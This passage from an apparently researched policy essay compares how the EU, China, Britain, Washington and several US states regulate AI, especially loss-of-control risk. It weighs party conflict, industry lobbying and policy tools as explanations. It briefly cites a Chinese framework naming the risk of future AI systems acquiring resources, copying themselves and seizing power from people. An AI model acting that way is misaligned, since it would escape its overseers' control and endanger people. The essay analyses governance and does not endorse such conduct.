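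The code of practice published in July 2025, whose safety chapter Bengio helped write, explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and Musk's company xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that they do.

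The European Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The main resistance had come from national governments with AI companies to protect. In late 2023 France and Germany, home to the developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha, joined Italy in asking for self-regulation of the underlying models. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying parts of the act.

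That November, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, by up to 16 months, saying the technical standards weren't ready. It left the duties on loss of control largely unchanged, perhaps because they affect a few developers while the high-risk rules affect thousands of businesses. As in Britain, protections against present harms were weakened first. AI ethics critics could reasonably see this as support for their fear that warnings about future AI distract from those harms, though ordinary lobbying explains it just as well.

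### China

Chinese officials have talked about loss of control more openly than many Western ones. China signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of potentially catastrophic harm. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, says AI should always remain under human control. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that listed the risk of future systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and trying to seize power from people. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities.

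Hinton says China's leaders understand the danger, and thinks it helps that so many of them trained as engineers. His account deserves some weight because he has met senior Chinese officials and has no product to sell. But it relies on what officials chose to tell a famous visitor, and he may be more inclined to believe them because he has long hoped that governments will cooperate to prevent an AI takeover.

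Official statements, like those of the chief executives discussed earlier, are weak evidence of what the speaker believes. A government that feared losing control of AI would call for human control, but so would one that wanted foreign goodwill or a larger say in international rules. Outsiders can't attend the meetings where leaders set priorities, and Chinese journalists and company staff can't safely contradict the official account.

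The rules China imposes on companies are better evidence of its concern about AI risk than its officials' speeches. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow binding rules, and many must pass a security assessment first. These rules mostly concern political content, fraud, privacy and social stability. They show that the state can hold back a product, but there is no publicly known case of it stopping a model for fear of losing control of it. Such a case would give foreign governments much stronger evidence than another speech.

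American opponents of a slowdown often assume that China would race ahead. An agreement might be possible if China's leaders are as worried as Hinton believes, but a skeptical senator has no good way to check whether they are.

### Comparing the explanations

The table is a rough summary, and the entries for party conflict are judgments rather than measurements.

| Government | Party conflict over AI risk | Leading developers based there | Main response |
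| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Low | Many | Disclosure, after a veto |
| New York | Low | Few | Disclosure, after a rewrite |
| Illinois | Low | Few | Disclosure and audits |
| Britain | Low | Google DeepMind | Voluntary testing |
| European Union | Low | Mistral | Binding duties to reduce risk |
| China | None in public | Many | Binding rules, mainly on other risks |
| Washington | Growing | Many | Voluntary testing |

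Party conflict explains these differences poorly. Five governments with little party conflict produced responses ranging from voluntary tests to fines of 3 percent of revenue, and Britain's response ended up close to Washington's. Party conflict may still block a law in Congress, where a bill needs votes from both parties, but California's veto shows that a bill can fail without it.

The presence of AI companies explains governments' responses better. The EU has few leading developers and the strictest rules, and the member governments with companies to protect asked for weaker rules. Newsom mentioned California's AI companies near the start of his veto message. New York fits less well, since Hochul weakened a bill even though none of the largest developers has its headquarters there. But companies can lobby outside their home states, and City & State links her changes to pressure from AI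 developers.

The choice of policy tool best explains what became law in the American states. All three passed disclosure requirements, but no ban on releasing dangerous models survived. This partly fits the theory of party triggers, in which milder tools divide the parties less. But legislators in California and New York passed the stronger versions by wide margins, and the governors objected. So the choice of tool seems to have mattered less for keeping the parties together than for satisfying the governors, who could veto the bills, and the companies they listened to.

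How much one leader can do alone depends on the political system. A British prime minister can set up a testing institute without anyone else's approval, and a US governor can veto a bill that legislators spent a year on. In the EU, many governments and parties have to agree before a law passes, but once it has, no single leader can revoke it as Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

Seven governments are too few to separate these influences. Four explanations, each either present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations have no example. The cases also aren't independent, because New York and Illinois copied California, which borrowed from the EU, and all of them reacted to the same companies and news. Timing matters too, since California's veto came well before Mythos and Illinois passed its law after it. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on independent AI audits,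 an idea he had rejected two years earlier as part of SB 1047. The models had changed in that time, though the arguments for audits had hardly changed.
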